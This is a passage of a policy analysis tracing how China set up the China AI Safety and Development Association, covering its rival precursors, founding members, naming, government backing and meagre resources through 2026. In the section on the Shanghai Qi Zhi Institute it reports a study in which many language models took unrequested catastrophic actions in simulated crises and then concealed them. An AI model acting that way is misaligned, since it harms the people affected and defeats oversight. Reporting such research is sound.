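Others looked at the network's website and had doubts. Elmgren and Guest (2024) found in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies doing similar work to the British and American institutes, that the homepage only linked to the member institutions' existing work on AI safety and governance. It did not say who ran the network or how it had started. They connected it to Zeng through his post and through the style of its web address, which matched those of other organisations he had founded. The site had no Chinese version, which is odd for a body meant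 to coordinate Chinese researchers. Araujo and colleagues saw relatively little government involvement and could not tell whether the network had contributed anything to the listed projects or whether the members would have done them anyway.

When these researchers examined the network, it fell short of a national institute because it had no government mandate and no visible work of its own. That doesn't show it was a sham. It was three or four months old, and an English directory of Chinese safety work could help foreigners who don't know whom to contact.

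### The case the advocates made

According to Elmgren and Guest's article *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called in July for China to establish an institute so that it could take part in the growing international network. At Concordia AI's forum, Xue Lan said China should be included in global discussions of AI safety and promised that it would include others in the initiatives it led, but he did not ask for an institute.

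Yao's reasons for wanting an institute went beyond diplomacy. At WAIC that month, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". But he and Zhang argued for an institute on the grounds that it would let China take part in international meetings. That was probably the better argument to put to officials, because even those who dismiss the risk of human extinction may dislike China having no seat at a meeting that Britain, Japan and Singapore attend.

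At WAIC, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of influential policy advisers released "AI Safety as Global Public Goods", a report with a more elaborate argument. Xue was the lead drafter. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep people from using. Private companies tend to supply too little of it because they can't charge everyone who benefits. The drafters applied this idea to the products of safety research, such as tools for assessing risk and libraries of shared resources. According to Sheehan, they wanted governments to pay for these products and spread them through international networks of safety-focused institutions.

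The reasoning applies well to AI safety tests. If researchers in London find a reliable way to check whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, researchers in Beijing can use the same method at almost no extra cost, and everyone is safer if they do. But the reasoning also gives a government an excuse to wait, because if the British pay for the tests and publish them, China can have them free. An advocate could answer that governments won't publish their most sensitive tests and will share them only with a partner they know. That is a decent reason for China to have an institute, or at least an authorised contact, but not to create a new institute, because the Shanghai lab or another existing body could also join a network that shares such tests.

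### What the Third Plenum decided

From 15 to 18 July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that takes place roughly every five years and sets the direction of economic and social policy. The plenum's decision included a clause on AI, which was more useful to the advocates than a conference speech. The Party's official English version of the clause is a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

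*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so both translators had to choose. Concordia AI noted that the Party's translators chose "safety", whereas translations of some earlier documents used "security". The choice shows how the Party wanted foreigners to read the clause, but the Chinese text remains ambiguous.

The clause's position in the document is better evidence of what the leaders meant. It appears in the part on national security, under public security governance, near items on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological threats. The item just before it is on cybersecurity. The leaders dealt with AI-generated content briefly in a different section. Sheehan concludes that they had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics, rather than the political content that takes up most of China's existing AI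 rules.

The Party's follow-up material did not clarify which threats the Party meant. An official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, none of which has much to do with losing control of an AI system. A Party study guide warned against sacrificing safety for development. An opinion article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, came closest to what Yao and Xue had been saying. Written by a senior official in Jiangsu Province, it called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models safe and controllable. Publication there gives the article some weight, but it was not an announcement of national policy.

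The clause commits the state to create some arrangement for overseeing AI safety. It sets no deadline or budget, puts no ministry in charge and does not mention an institute. Singer and colleagues point out that the decision did not necessarily imply one, although some people took it as a sign that the leadership might regard frontier AI safety as a priority.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because the clause is about regulation. The foreign institutes don't regulate, so a Chinese copy could have given a regulator tests and advice, but could not by itself have been the supervision system the Party wanted. The government could also build that system without an institute. The CAC already requires companies to register public chatbots and gets access to the models before release. It and its local offices registered 238 generative AI systems in 2024. If the CAC added a test of whether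 models help with biological weapons to that process, it would partly carry out the plenum's decision with its existing staff and powers.

Officials' next steps fit this cautious reading. A senior official of the national legislature had signalled a preference for applying existing rules flexibly and running local trials before passing a national AI law, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. In early 2025 Concordia AI thought the Party's clause would certainly be implemented, but the only action it could point to was on technical standards. That January a national standards committee published a draft list of AI standards to develop, including some on loss of control and on AI-enabled cyberattacks.

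The clause still helped the campaign. Officials have to show that they are carrying out a plenum decision, and people with a ready proposal can offer it as a way to do so. By late August Sheehan had heard rumours that important figures and institutions were pushing for an institute and that the government was seriously considering it, though the government had made no official statement.

### Beijing, Shanghai and a slide in New York

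As the rumours spread, several groups began to look like candidates for the national institute. Their names were confusingly similar, and outsiders could learn little about most of them.

| Body | Appeared | Who was behind it | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI Safety Network | June 2024 | Apparently Zeng Yi | English-only website with links to members' earlier work |
| Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory | July 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance centre and a city centre for information security certification | Stated aims: standards, technical tools, service to the AI industry |
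| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | September 2024 | Various bodies in Beijing, with Zeng as director | Reported plans for a safety assessment system and a "Safe AI Foundation Model" |
| China AI Development and Safety Network | Online by September 2024 | Unknown | Website that named no people or organisations |

Shanghai was the first of the two cities to act. The city's economic and internet regulators supported its laboratory, and the organisers unveiled it at the closing ceremony of WAIC. The launch came about a week before the plenum, so it can't have been a response to the published decision. Zhuang Mudi, a senior city government official, had told Concordia AI's forum a few days earlier that Shanghai meant to play a leading role in AI safety and governance, and mentioned testing large models and supporting safety researchers. By January 2025, Concordia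 AI had found no news of any activity by the laboratory since its launch.

Beijing's institute courted foreigners more openly. Its Chinese name translates more directly as "laboratory" than "institute", but its English website used the abbreviation "Beijing-AISI", which foreign officials would recognise. In October it hosted a meeting with the British institute. It also had the advantage of Zeng, who had attended the Bletchley summit and served on a United Nations advisory body on AI.

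Elmgren and Guest described both city bodies as "not-so-subtly vying for a promotion to the national level". The bodies' timing and names support this reading, but neither city is on record as a candidate. Each also had ordinary reasons to want such a laboratory, since both compete for AI companies and want to influence the standards those companies will have to meet. If national leaders did prefer local trials, as the legislature's official suggested, two city laboratories were also a normal way for China to start.

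In a September 2024 speech at the United Nations, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. The name differed from those of the network he had announced in June and the institute he directed in Beijing. "Development" now came before "safety", an order that would please officials who want AI safety work to serve growth. The new name is also an exact translation of the Chinese name of CnAISDA, which launched five months later.

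So somebody had probably settled on the name and the form of a network by the autumn, though not necessarily with government approval. The anonymous website in the table had the same Chinese name and was online that September, according to DigiChina, but in late October and early November several Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing still said that no Chinese equivalent had been announced. Zeng may have known about a decision that others didn't. He may also have been trying to encourage one by speaking about the network as if it existed, as he had in June.

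### What the new body would be

According to Singer and colleagues, the people involved seemed to be arguing about what form the institute would take, who would lead it and who could join. The debate was mostly private, and much of what outsiders know about the options comes from the candidates' positions and from analysts who set out the choices at the time.

Elmgren and Guest argued for a single body. Without one, foreign institutes have to work out which Chinese organisations matter, and may waste time on several with doubtful influence instead of building a close relationship with the right one. A body with an official mandate would also be better at getting Chinese ministries and companies to agree before it spoke for them abroad. It would presumably have an established way to take questions to senior Party leaders, which matters if a foreign government needs an answer about a dangerous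 model within days.

Setting up a national institute was difficult because several organisations were already doing the work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identifies three state-backed bodies that each did some work in all the areas the foreign institutes cover: research and testing, standards, and international cooperation. They were the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. Xue's institute at Tsinghua specialised in international cooperation, and a national committee on cybersecurity standards wrote the technical rules for generative AI. Making one of these the national institute would have meant passing over the others. A new organisation would have had to hire away their people or win authority over them. Elmgren and Guest thought that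 China would draw on the existing bodies either way, perhaps by combining them in a consortium.

A related choice was whether the institute would test models at home or represent China abroad. Concordia AI's database listed more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of 2024, and at least three government-backed research institutions had published tests for frontier risks. The CAC had its own tests for companies seeking approval. A new testing body would have had to show all of these organisations why it was needed. No organisation, however, had a mandate to speak for China to the foreign institutes. When Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the director of the American institute took part, but China had no equivalent official to send.

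Representing China abroad was therefore the easier job to give a new body, because it took no powers from existing agencies, but it was less valuable for safety than testing. The CAC's tests dealt mainly with political content, discrimination and commercial violations, so China still had no official body responsible for checking whether a new model could help with a biological attack or evade its operators. Foreign institutes would also have less reason to exchange testing methods with a counterpart that didn't test anything. Someone as worried as Yao would want the new body to do both jobs, but his public argument for joining the network could succeed even if it only represented China.

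The choice of ministry would have influenced the institute's direction. The CAC was the only regulator already deciding whether a chatbot could launch, and an institute under it would have been close to those decisions. But *Chinese AISI Counterparts* warns that democratic governments may not want to work with the country's main internet censor. The industry ministry, which oversees CAICT, had testers to offer. It also had a strong interest in helping companies grow. The science ministry had sent Wu to Bletchley and partly funded the Beijing academy. Sheehan described several parts of the state competing to lead AI governance in 2024. Even after the launch, Singer and colleagues could not establish which of them had backed the project. They thought it might have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful planning agency that had become more active on AI.

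Elmgren and Guest considered Yao the natural choice to direct an institute because of his scientific standing and his letter from Xi. They also mentioned Zeng, Xue and the heads of three state-backed laboratories. One of those heads, Gao Wen, had lectured the Politburo on AI, but his laboratory's close links to the Chinese military would have made him an awkward representative at meetings with the Americans.

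### Why officials held back

The simplest explanation for the delay is bureaucratic. A new national body needs agreement among ministries that compete for authority over the same area, and this one had no Chinese precedent. Sheehan expected both building consensus and political wrangling to be significant hurdles.

Pride may have mattered too. China wants to lead in AI governance and usually argues that the United Nations should be the main forum for it. Setting up an AI safety institute meant adopting a British idea to join a network that the American government was organising. Elmgren and Guest noted how Anglo-American the model could look from Asia, where even Japan's institute had an official name of English words written in Japanese characters.

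Even with a national institute, China might not have been invited to join the international network. In September 2024 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said only that officials were still working out which scientists might come to the network's first meeting. When the network met in San Francisco that November, China was not among its ten members, though some experts from Chinese institutions joined parts of the meeting.

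DigiChina's analysts thought China was left out at least partly because it had no institute, but the guest list casts some doubt on that.

Kenya and Australia had no institute either, and Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement, yet both received invitations. Creating an institute might have removed an excuse for excluding China, but the Americans could still have refused to invite it, and Donald Trump's election that month made an invitation less likely.

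The priority leaders placed on catching up with the United States gave them another, more basic reason to be careful. Chinese policy advisers like to quote an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. An institute with the power to test Chinese models could slow down Chinese companies while their American rivals carried on, whereas one that mainly attended meetings would not.

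In the last months of 2024 there were several signs that an official national body was close, but the year ended without an announcement. When CnAISDA finally appeared, shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, its website listed eight member institutions, which did not include Beijing-AISI or the Shanghai laboratory.

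## The founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA had a website before its public launch. DigiChina reported that by 6 February 2025, five days before CnAISDA's first event, the official list of side events at the Paris AI Action Summit described the association as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". The website was only in English, many of its links didn't work, and it listed no director.

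### The launch in Paris

China sent a much more senior official to Paris than the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley. Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier, came as Xi Jinping's special representative, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. But the mood had turned against safety. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Many Chinese participants felt attention had moved to development and innovation, according to Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events. China was announcing its counterpart to the AI safety institutes while the American government was losing interest in such institutes.

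On 10 February, the day before the launch, Fu Ying spoke about the new body on a panel with Yoshua Bengio and the American scholar Alondra Nelson at a Tony Blair Institute forum. Asked why China had no AI safety institute, she replied that it had already set up a network "with government support" that was equivalent to other countries' institutes, according to Tsinghua University's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). Two days later she repeated this in a *South China Morning Post* article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), and argued that rivalry between China and the United States was itself a safety problem, alongside the risks from using AI today and from more advanced systems later. She had told Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

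The launch took place on 11 February. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a laboratory led by Andrew Yao, organised it with Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua. More than 150 people registered on site and over 140,000 watched online, according to Tsinghua University's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Xue, who chaired the meeting, called the association China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent China in dealings with foreign institutes. He also presented it as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had launched in 2023. This tied a new and little-known body to a policy that no Chinese official would oppose.

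The event was officially about international cooperation on AI safety and "inclusive development", and several speakers focused on development. Hu Guodong, who directs an AI evaluation laboratory under the industry ministry, described what AI was doing for Chinese farms, factories, shops and hospitals. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, described five stages toward machines that think like people, ending with consciousness, and placed current systems between the second and third. Yao said that China's safety research teams were growing and that AI brought many risks as well as benefits. This was much milder than his warning the previous summer that people might be "eliminated".

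The foreign speakers were blunter. Max Tegmark, whose comments eight months earlier had led Chinese panellists to endorse the idea of a national institute, said that powerful AI systems should have to pass safety tests before release, as new drugs do. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, thought the United Nations could do only a limited amount about extreme risks. He argued that preventing a loss of control over frontier AI depended more on the few countries that had the technology, and that a global network of safety institutes would be key. This was a better argument for CnAISDA than any attributed to the Chinese speakers in Tsinghua's summary of the day.

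The February date comes from the founders, who repeated it in Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The members had probably agreed to form the association somewhat earlier, since its website was online by 6 February. Some later accounts put the founding in June 2025, including 4o4 AI's *Promising signals on AI governance from China*, which summarises a memo from the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Singer and colleagues published the first detailed study of CnAISDA that month, which may explain the mistake.

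### The eight founding members

Concordia AI sorts the founders into three types:

- universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- government think tanks: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry.

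Zeng Yi has a place in the association through the Institute of Automation, although Beijing-AISI, the city institute he directs, does not. Peking University's contribution is harder to identify. The university adds prestige and employs Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI, but AI Frontiers names nobody from there among the association's leaders.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory brings technical research and experience in testing models. As of late 2024, it had done little work with foreigners, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, IAPS's web summary of Elmgren and Guest's survey. The similarly named Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory is not a member of the association.

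The Beijing academy had better foreign contacts. It was closely involved in IDAIS and had worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But in March 2025, a month after the launch, the American government put the academy on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. They may still talk to its researchers, but according to AI Frontiers, the listing is likely to discourage such conversations because the limits are unclear for a subject as technical as AI.

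The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is less well known abroad, but some of its research directly addresses the dangers that worry Yao. In March 2025, its researchers and colleagues at Tsinghua published a study of how AI agents behave in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 leading language models. Concordia AI reports that many of the models took catastrophic actions that nobody had asked for and then tried to cover them up, and that those with stronger reasoning often did worse.

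CAICT brings links to industry and to the people who write technical standards. It published a framework for AI security in 2018, before AI safety was an established field. Its vice president, Wei Liang, spoke at the launch and is also vice chair of a standards group at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising participant, because it had played only a small part in international discussions of AI policy and had little connection to AI specifically. CCID does research for the government, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and has an arm that offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle coordination and support for CnAISDA, as it seems to do for industry groups, or that it may advocate for industrial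 development among members who care mainly about safety.

The second explanation seems more likely. Tsinghua, not CCID, provided the association's contact details and helped organise its launch, so CCID was not obviously doing the office work. According to Concordia AI, CCID's dean, Zhang Li, was also among the experts at a CnAISDA session in Shanghai that July. This suggests that CCID does more than provide support, but the evidence is thin, and CCID could be doing both jobs.

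### Tsinghua's central place

When DigiChina examined the website, it listed ten experts but not their roles. In October 2025, AI Frontiers highlighted several of them, including Yao; Xue; Zeng; Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory; Wei Kai of CAICT; and Xu Wei, a colleague of Yao's at Tsinghua. AI Frontiers also counts Fu as a leader and the main public spokesperson, although she had no listed role when Singer and colleagues checked.

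Three of these seven people are at Tsinghua, or four counting Fu. The association's address and telephone number are also at Tsinghua. After the launch, the university summarised speeches by eight people: four of its own professors, two foreigners and two people who worked for bodies under the industry ministry. Xue's institute organised the event with a Shanghai institute led by Yao, a Tsinghua professor.

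Singer and colleagues attribute this partly to the university's history. Its founders drew on American models of education, and it has kept up foreign partnerships since. Xue is also dean of Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme at Tsinghua in which about 80 per cent of the students come from outside China. The university was a sensible home for a body whose main job is to talk to foreigners. It also had people with access to the government in each relevant field: Yao in computer science, Xue in policy and Fu in diplomacy.

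The drawback is that foreigners may find it hard to tell whether they are dealing with a national body or a few well-connected professors. CnAISDA had no secretariat, so a foreign official who contacted it would be dealing with Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues thought that the Tsinghua group might form the secretariat if CnAISDA ever created one.

### The six points of the founding initiative

At the launch, CnAISDA presented a document in English and Chinese called the "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". It makes six proposals:

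1. Build a global framework for AI safety with the United Nations as the central forum, in which national safety institutes lead discussion of common risks and share good practice. The international community should know about the most advanced AI systems and be able to curb dangerous models.
2. Cooperate against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs.
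3. Agree on risks and red lines, set early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and invest more in research on AI safety technology.
4. Share information on safety standards, regulation and research among companies, governments and research institutions.
5. Set up international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess global risks, and exchange safety research and tools.
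6. Help developing countries to govern AI, for example by building infrastructure and platforms for safety testing.

Most of these proposals are for governments or the "international community" to carry out. The document sets no deadlines and assigns no tasks to the eight members, so signing it would not have required the Shanghai AI Laboratory to test any more models.

By early 2025, several governments had lost interest in the extreme risks that had prompted the first safety institutes. When France and India announced theirs that January, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's founders, however, included existential risk in their first public document, at a summit where the subject was out of favor, and said they had their government's support.

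A threshold is a limit that people choose in advance, so that others can tell when a developer has crossed it. Governments might agree, for instance, that if a test shows a model helping untrained people complete a certain number of steps towards making a pathogen, its developer must report the result and add safeguards. The thresholds appear only in the English text. The Chinese version asks for "early warning" (预警) about such systems, which could mean no more than an expert committee issuing a warning when it sees fit.

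The translator may have used "thresholds" only because the word was common in English discussions of AI safety by then. The difference matters because officials in Beijing would read the Chinese text, which doesn't call for a limit. Singer and colleagues see a possible sign of the group's influence in the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. The official summary called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". That is close to the Chinese wording of the initiative, which also omits thresholds.

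But officials had probably been considering AI safety already. On 25 February, two weeks after the launch, the government released a revised national emergency plan that listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Such a plan takes much longer than two weeks to write, so the Paris document can't have prompted its inclusion, though the scientists may have influenced the plan through earlier advice.

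CnAISDA's request for money is a single clause that encourages countries "to increase investment in the research and development of AI safety technologies". It specifies no amount, share of spending or date, so any increase would satisfy it. Yao and Xue, the two most prominent speakers at the launch, had co-written the paper that asked companies and governments for at least a third of their AI R&D budgets. CnAISDA's request is addressed to countries, whereas the paper also named major technology companies, which have most of the money.

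Nobody involved has explained the missing figure. The most likely reason is that the two men were now speaking for eight institutions, two of them under a ministry that promotes industrial growth. As private signatories, they could ask for a third without embarrassing anyone. If a body claiming to represent China had made the same request, foreigners would have wanted to know whether China would pay it.

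The first point calls for the means to curb "the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", and the Chinese text refers more exactly to their distribution. This is difficult because Chinese companies mostly favour open-source AI, which anyone can download, and a developer can't recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. In her newspaper article that week, Fu defended open source, arguing that outsiders find security flaws sooner. Bengio, who had debated this with her on the panel, agreed that openness made flaws easier to find but worried about criminals using the models. The initiative doesn't cover how to decide that a model is too dangerous to release openly, though curbing its distribution would depend on that decision.

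### Why a network, and what it costs

Fu explained at the Tony Blair Institute's forum why the new body was a network. Many government departments, institutions and companies in China were already working on AI safety, she said, and a network let them all take part and share what they knew. Her description made the body sound more inclusive than it was, since none of its eight founders was a company.

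With a network, the state also did not have to choose among the rival bidders. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing academy could both join, continue their own work and gain some standing abroad, without either taking orders from the other. The Party could later give the network more power, promote one of its members or let it lapse, without having to close a government agency.

CnAISDA's structure gives it little formal authority. Geopolitechs calls it "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body" and doubts that listing the country's best institutions under one name achieves much without giving them an agenda, powers and resources. Suppose the British institute found that a new Chinese model gave usable help with making a nerve agent, and wanted the developer to fix it within a week. It could call Tsinghua, and Yao or Xue could call the company or a ministry. People would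 probably listen to them because of their standing. But nothing in the network's published design would let them order the company to act, or order CAICT, which answers to the industry ministry, to repeat the test.

The British institute can't give orders to companies either, but its own staff can rerun the test the next morning, and its director can speak for part of the British government. CnAISDA's members would first have to agree on who should rerun it.

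Geopolitechs takes the loose structure as a sign that Chinese research institutions lack unified leadership on AI safety and that the government either hasn't decided on its approach or likes things as they are. Singer and colleagues see the structure as more deliberate. Both could be right, since an undecided government has good reason to prefer an arrangement it can easily change. For foreigners, even a weak network was an improvement on 2024, when they had to guess which of several Chinese bodies to approach.

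### "Safety" or "development", "association" or "network"

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". In English the founders put "safety" first, dropped "research" and replaced "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues think the founders may have chosen the order to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development as the main focus at home. A name with "safety" alone would have been surprising in China, because balancing development and security (also *anquan*) is one of Xi's central messages, as DigiChina points out.

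The English name may use "Association" instead of "Network" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined. The founding initiative has the same substitution. Its Chinese introduction lists "safety research networks" among the forms that countries have chosen for this work, where the English version has "associations". The website's address contains "aisi", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute, although neither the Chinese nor the English name includes the word "institute".

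The people involved did not use the English name consistently at first:

| Where the name appeared | English name |
|---|---|
| Zeng Yi's slide at the United Nations, September 2024 | China AI Development and Safety Research Network |
| CnAISDA's website, early February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association |
| Fu Ying's remarks in Paris, 10 February 2025 | Chinese AI Safety and Development Network |
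| Headline of Tsinghua's report on the launch, 12 February 2025 | China AI Development and Safety Association |
| Last paragraph of the same report | China AI Safety and Development Association |
| Tsinghua's description, July 2026 | China AI Safety and Development Association |

In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues thought the English name might still change. A year later, Tsinghua University was still using the English name from the original website, but described the body as "a collaborative network". The Chinese name included the word for "network" throughout, which describes what the founders built more accurately than the English name does.

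### The evidence for government backing

At the launch, the evidence that the Chinese government supported CnAISDA came almost entirely from people who had helped to build it. Fu said so in Paris and in print, and Tsinghua's report on the event has similar wording. Singer and colleagues find the claim credible. Fu, a former vice minister, would have taken a serious risk by announcing a national body abroad without permission, and she announced it while a vice premier was in Paris for the same summit. Chinese state media also covered the launch extensively, which they would hardly have done if the government disowned the body.

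Outsiders were unsure whether CnAISDA was a government body. MLex, a trade news service, called it "semi-governmental" in *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025). DigiChina saw no clear sign that it was a government office, though some members are under ministries and all are subject to state supervision. The summit officially labelled it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute" on its programme, but that doesn't prove that Beijing had given it a mandate. In its review of the first three months of 2025, Concordia AI noted that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association.

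In July 2025, at a session CnAISDA organised at WAIC, Huo Fupeng said that several institutions had established the association "with the support of the government". Huo heads a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and Concordia AI describes his statement as the first public confirmation by an official. Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened the session.

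Huo's statement confirms that the association had official approval, but neither his quoted remark nor Fu's statements specify whether "support" meant money, a mandate to negotiate or simply permission to go ahead. The approval may have come from the planning commission. Huo, the first official to confirm it, worked there, and Singer and colleagues had suggested the commission as a possible sponsor a month before he spoke. But the industry ministry could also have been the sponsor, since two of the association's members, CAICT and CCID, belong to it, and the commission may have sent a speaker only because it coordinates policy across the whole economy. In October 2025, AI Frontiers still described the association's relationship with the government as ambiguous.

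## What the association has done since 2025, and with what means

CnAISDA gained no visible resources from government support in its first eight months. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. The same team reported this again in October, in an AI Frontiers article that drew largely on the earlier study, so the article mainly shows that nothing obvious had changed over the summer.

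### Staff and money

The October finding appears to be the latest published on the association's staff or budget. The evidence from 2026 is indirect. The association's website was still online on 1 April, when researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consulted it for their July memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. Also in July, Tsinghua University listed the same eight founders as at the launch.

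Sheehan wrote *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026. He reports that he and others "were told" that the association, although not formally part of the government, comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency. This fits the earlier guesses about its sponsor. It also makes the association's lack of money more notable, because Sheehan describes the commission as having significant power over funding. He could not tell whether the association had any power beyond what its members already had.

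None of these accounts mentions an employee, a grant or a secretariat. As far as outsiders can tell, little had changed by mid-2026, since Tsinghua would probably have publicized a new budget. But a small office or a ministry payment could have gone unreported.

The British institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 staff by June 2025, when it was 19 months old. CnAISDA reached the same age in September 2026 with no known employees. The gap existed from the start because only Britain created a new agency.

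In 2025, Britain's institute also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and free computing time, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. Chinese scientists researching how to keep AI systems under control can't apply to CnAISDA for similar support.

The comparison understates China's capacity because CnAISDA's members employ many AI researchers whose salaries appear in the members' own accounts, and a full count would include some of them. But those researchers work for their own institutions. Borrowed staff can run a conference, and a university can host seventy guests for an evening from its ordinary events budget, but testing frontier models requires engineers who stay for years and computing time bought every month. A network can fund such work, as Canada's example shows.

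### Meetings, research and tests

CnAISDA's known activities since its launch are nearly all meetings.

| Date | Event | CnAISDA's part | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Plenary on development and safety at WAIC, Shanghai | Organiser | Speeches, panels and a new version of voluntary company commitments |
| March 2026 | Visit by the Safe AI Forum to Tsinghua | Unnamed experts attended | Exchange of research findings |
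| July 2026 | Closed-door evening at WAIC, Shanghai | Organiser | Public summary and a statement of plans |

The 2025 plenary was the most prominent of these. It lasted three hours and was the first of WAIC's main forums or plenaries to focus explicitly on safety, according to Concordia AI. The three main forums in 2024 had covered global governance, industry and science. The number of smaller forums on AI safety and governance, however, barely changed, from 15 in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

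Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan all spoke, but none of them needed a new association to make their fears known. The speech by Yu Xiaohui, who runs CAICT, was more informative. He warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT advises officials and writes standards for companies, so its head has more influence than a professor over what Chinese developers must do.

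The association also hosted panels with foreign experts on topics such as the risks from interactions among many AI agents, and technical ways to verify that a country or company is keeping an agreement. AI Frontiers suggests that many in the audience were hearing these ideas for the first time. Much of that audience was presumably Chinese, since WAIC had until then been almost entirely domestic.

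The meeting in March 2026 was much smaller. Researchers from the Safe AI Forum, a foreign group that works on international cooperation over AI, visited Xue's institute at Tsinghua and presented work on international agreements about extreme risks. Experts from the association attended, according to I-AIIG (2026), the institute's own report. The report names scholars from Tsinghua and an engineer from CAICT but nobody from the association. More than a year after the association's launch, the institute, its closest partner, still gave its English name with the words in a different order, as "China AI Development & Safety Association".

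The July 2026 meeting was more technical than the plenary of 2025. More than 70 people came, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Tsinghua's summary, which is the only public account of what they heard, lists four talks:

- Yao divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking. He also described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety tests and on automating them.
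- Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities.
- Xu Wei, Yao's deputy at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, spoke about benchmarks for AI safety.
- Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". Models of this kind usually grade an organisation in stages, from improvised practice to established routine.

The meeting's title mentioned critical infrastructure, but nothing in the summary is about power grids, banks or hospitals. Participants went on to discuss whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards, and "the positioning and role of AI safety research institutions". The network had existed for 17 months without a published division of labour, so the second topic was a natural one.

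This conversation about research was useful, but Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory had done the research. In October 2025, AI Frontiers judged that CnAISDA was not yet set up to do significant research, testing or policy work of its own. No account from 2026 credits it with a technical paper. Its founding initiative is still the most substantial text associated with it, and the company commitments of July 2025 revised an existing CAICT document.

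CnAISDA doesn't test models, as Asia Society noted in mid-2026, though several of its members do. For example, CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 safety evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

The foreign institutes had begun running joint testing exercises before CnAISDA appeared, and DigiChina saw the new body as China's attempt to join them. Nobody has reported a joint test involving CnAISDA or a formal agreement between it and a foreign institute. Tsinghua would likely have mentioned any signed partnership after the July 2026 meeting, but it promised only that the association would "further strengthen exchanges and cooperation" with its counterparts.

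The American side is also partly at fault. According to Asia Society, American officials, including those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. Some technical knowledge still crosses borders. The Shanghai laboratory has used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and did not need CnAISDA to get it.

### Who speaks for China when governments meet

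CnAISDA's founders said it would represent China in dealings with foreign safety institutes. Governments have since begun to discuss AI with China directly, and the association has no announced role in those talks.

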